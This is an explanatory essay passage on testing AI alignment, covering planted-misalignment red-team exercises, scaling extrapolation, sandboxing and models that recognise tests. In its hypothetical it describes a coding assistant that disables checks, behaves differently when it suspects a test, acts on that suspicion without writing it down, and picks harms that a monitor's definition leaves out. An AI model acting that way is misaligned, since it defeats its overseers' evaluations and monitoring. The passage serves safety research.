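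Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the board itself. So a model can do very well on its training task without having the inductive bias that its performance suggests.

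The coding company could adapt the probe to test whether the assistant treats reviewed and unreviewed work alike. It would define states only by a task's content, then check whether the reviewed and unreviewed versions of a task get the same label after fine-tuning. Frequent disagreement would be a warning. Agreement would show that the network can ignore review when it learns arbitrary labels, but not that it ignores review when it writes code. The probe also covers only the states that somebody proposes.

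Another approach is to create the failure deliberately and test whether safeguards fix it. In UK AISI's version, a red team gives a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods it likes within a compute limit. A second team, which doesn't know what the red team did, then applies the alignment method, and the test measures how much of the bad behaviour remains. This can expose a safeguard that doesn't work. But as with auditing games, planted flaws may differ from those that arise in training, and success against 20 deliberately misaligned models doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

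Developers can also measure a bias in several small models and extrapolate to a large one. They should write down the prediction before training the large model so that they aren't tempted to fit the trend to the result. A smooth trend can miss a sudden change, as when insecure code affected only the largest open models in both runs. AISI lists it as an open question whether simple scaling laws could predict the model size at which signs of a hidden goal would rise sharply.

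UK AISI suggests an alternative to extrapolating the behaviour itself. Researchers would use a safety case to explain why a method should keep working on tasks that people can't supervise, then test an assumption in that explanation on tasks they can supervise. For the debate sketch, they could make small changes to the probabilities in today's debates and measure how often the answers change. The result is easier to interpret than a trend line, but UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may also be unusually easy for alignment methods.

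### Whether the regress ever ends

A sceptic can object that all of these tests are inductive. Developers who rely on them assume that the next run will resemble the 59 already observed, that untested shifts will resemble tested ones, or that large models will resemble small ones. Each assumption is an inductive bias of the developers' own, and any further tests used to support it need an assumption too. The meta-level no-free-lunch result makes the objection precise by showing that past successes give no reason to expect another without some further assumption.

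This argument is logically correct, and no experiment will refute it. But it applies equally to bridges and vaccines, and people still have good reasons to trust some bridges more than others. Assumptions differ in how much depends on them, how often people have tested them, and whether people would notice a failure in time to act.

The company's claim relies on several assumptions that differ greatly in these respects. One is that its computers will run version 12 tomorrow as they did today. Engineers have tested assumptions like that many times, and a failure would usually be obvious. Only a few dozen runs support the factor of two between simulated and real requests, but the company would soon notice a large error. If the real rate were one in a thousand, there would be about 20 harmful changes a day, and the eighth would typically occur within ten hours. The company also assumes that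 version 12 isn't waiting for a single valuable opportunity. It has hardly tested that assumption, and the first visible failure might be the one that does the serious harm.

A developer can't remove the last assumption by argument, but can rely on it less by limiting the assistant's access to valuable systems, which reduces the damage a failure could do. The debate sketch does this by choosing a setting where a few errors do little damage and training continually on new decisions. OpenAI's reliance on sandboxing during research has the same purpose, because it replaces an assumption about the model's goals with one about computer security. The security assumption is easier to test, but it can turn out to be false. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models.

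### Larger models, and models that recognize tests

This reply is much weaker when developers train a more capable model than any before it, because all the earlier tests were run on other systems. The stakes are also higher, and a failure may be harder to notice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI's leaders acknowledge that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold.

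Closely spaced thresholds would help by keeping each extrapolation short, but they require a way to measure the distance between one model and the next. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with similar perplexity could therefore differ greatly in the behaviour that matters.

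Models that recognize tests undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose version 12 recognizes 90% of the simulated requests and never does harm on those. Only 60,000 of its 600,000 clean tests are informative, so the upper limit on its rate of harm when it doesn't recognize a test is ten times as high. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no limit. Extra seeds and held-out tasks don't help if every trained network can recognize the new tests too. Small models may pass the tests and behave the same way in real use because they can't yet tell the two apart.

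According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that block a run. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. These measures should catch a model that writes that it suspects it is being tested. But if a model acts on that suspicion without writing it down, the measured rate of recognition would be too low, and the company would count too many of its tests as informative.

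The coding company scans every real change for disabled checks, so the assistant gains nothing by working out which changes are tests. This scan is the company's only source of evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the assistant. However, it protects only against what the company has defined as harm, and a capable saboteur would choose a harm that the definition leaves out.
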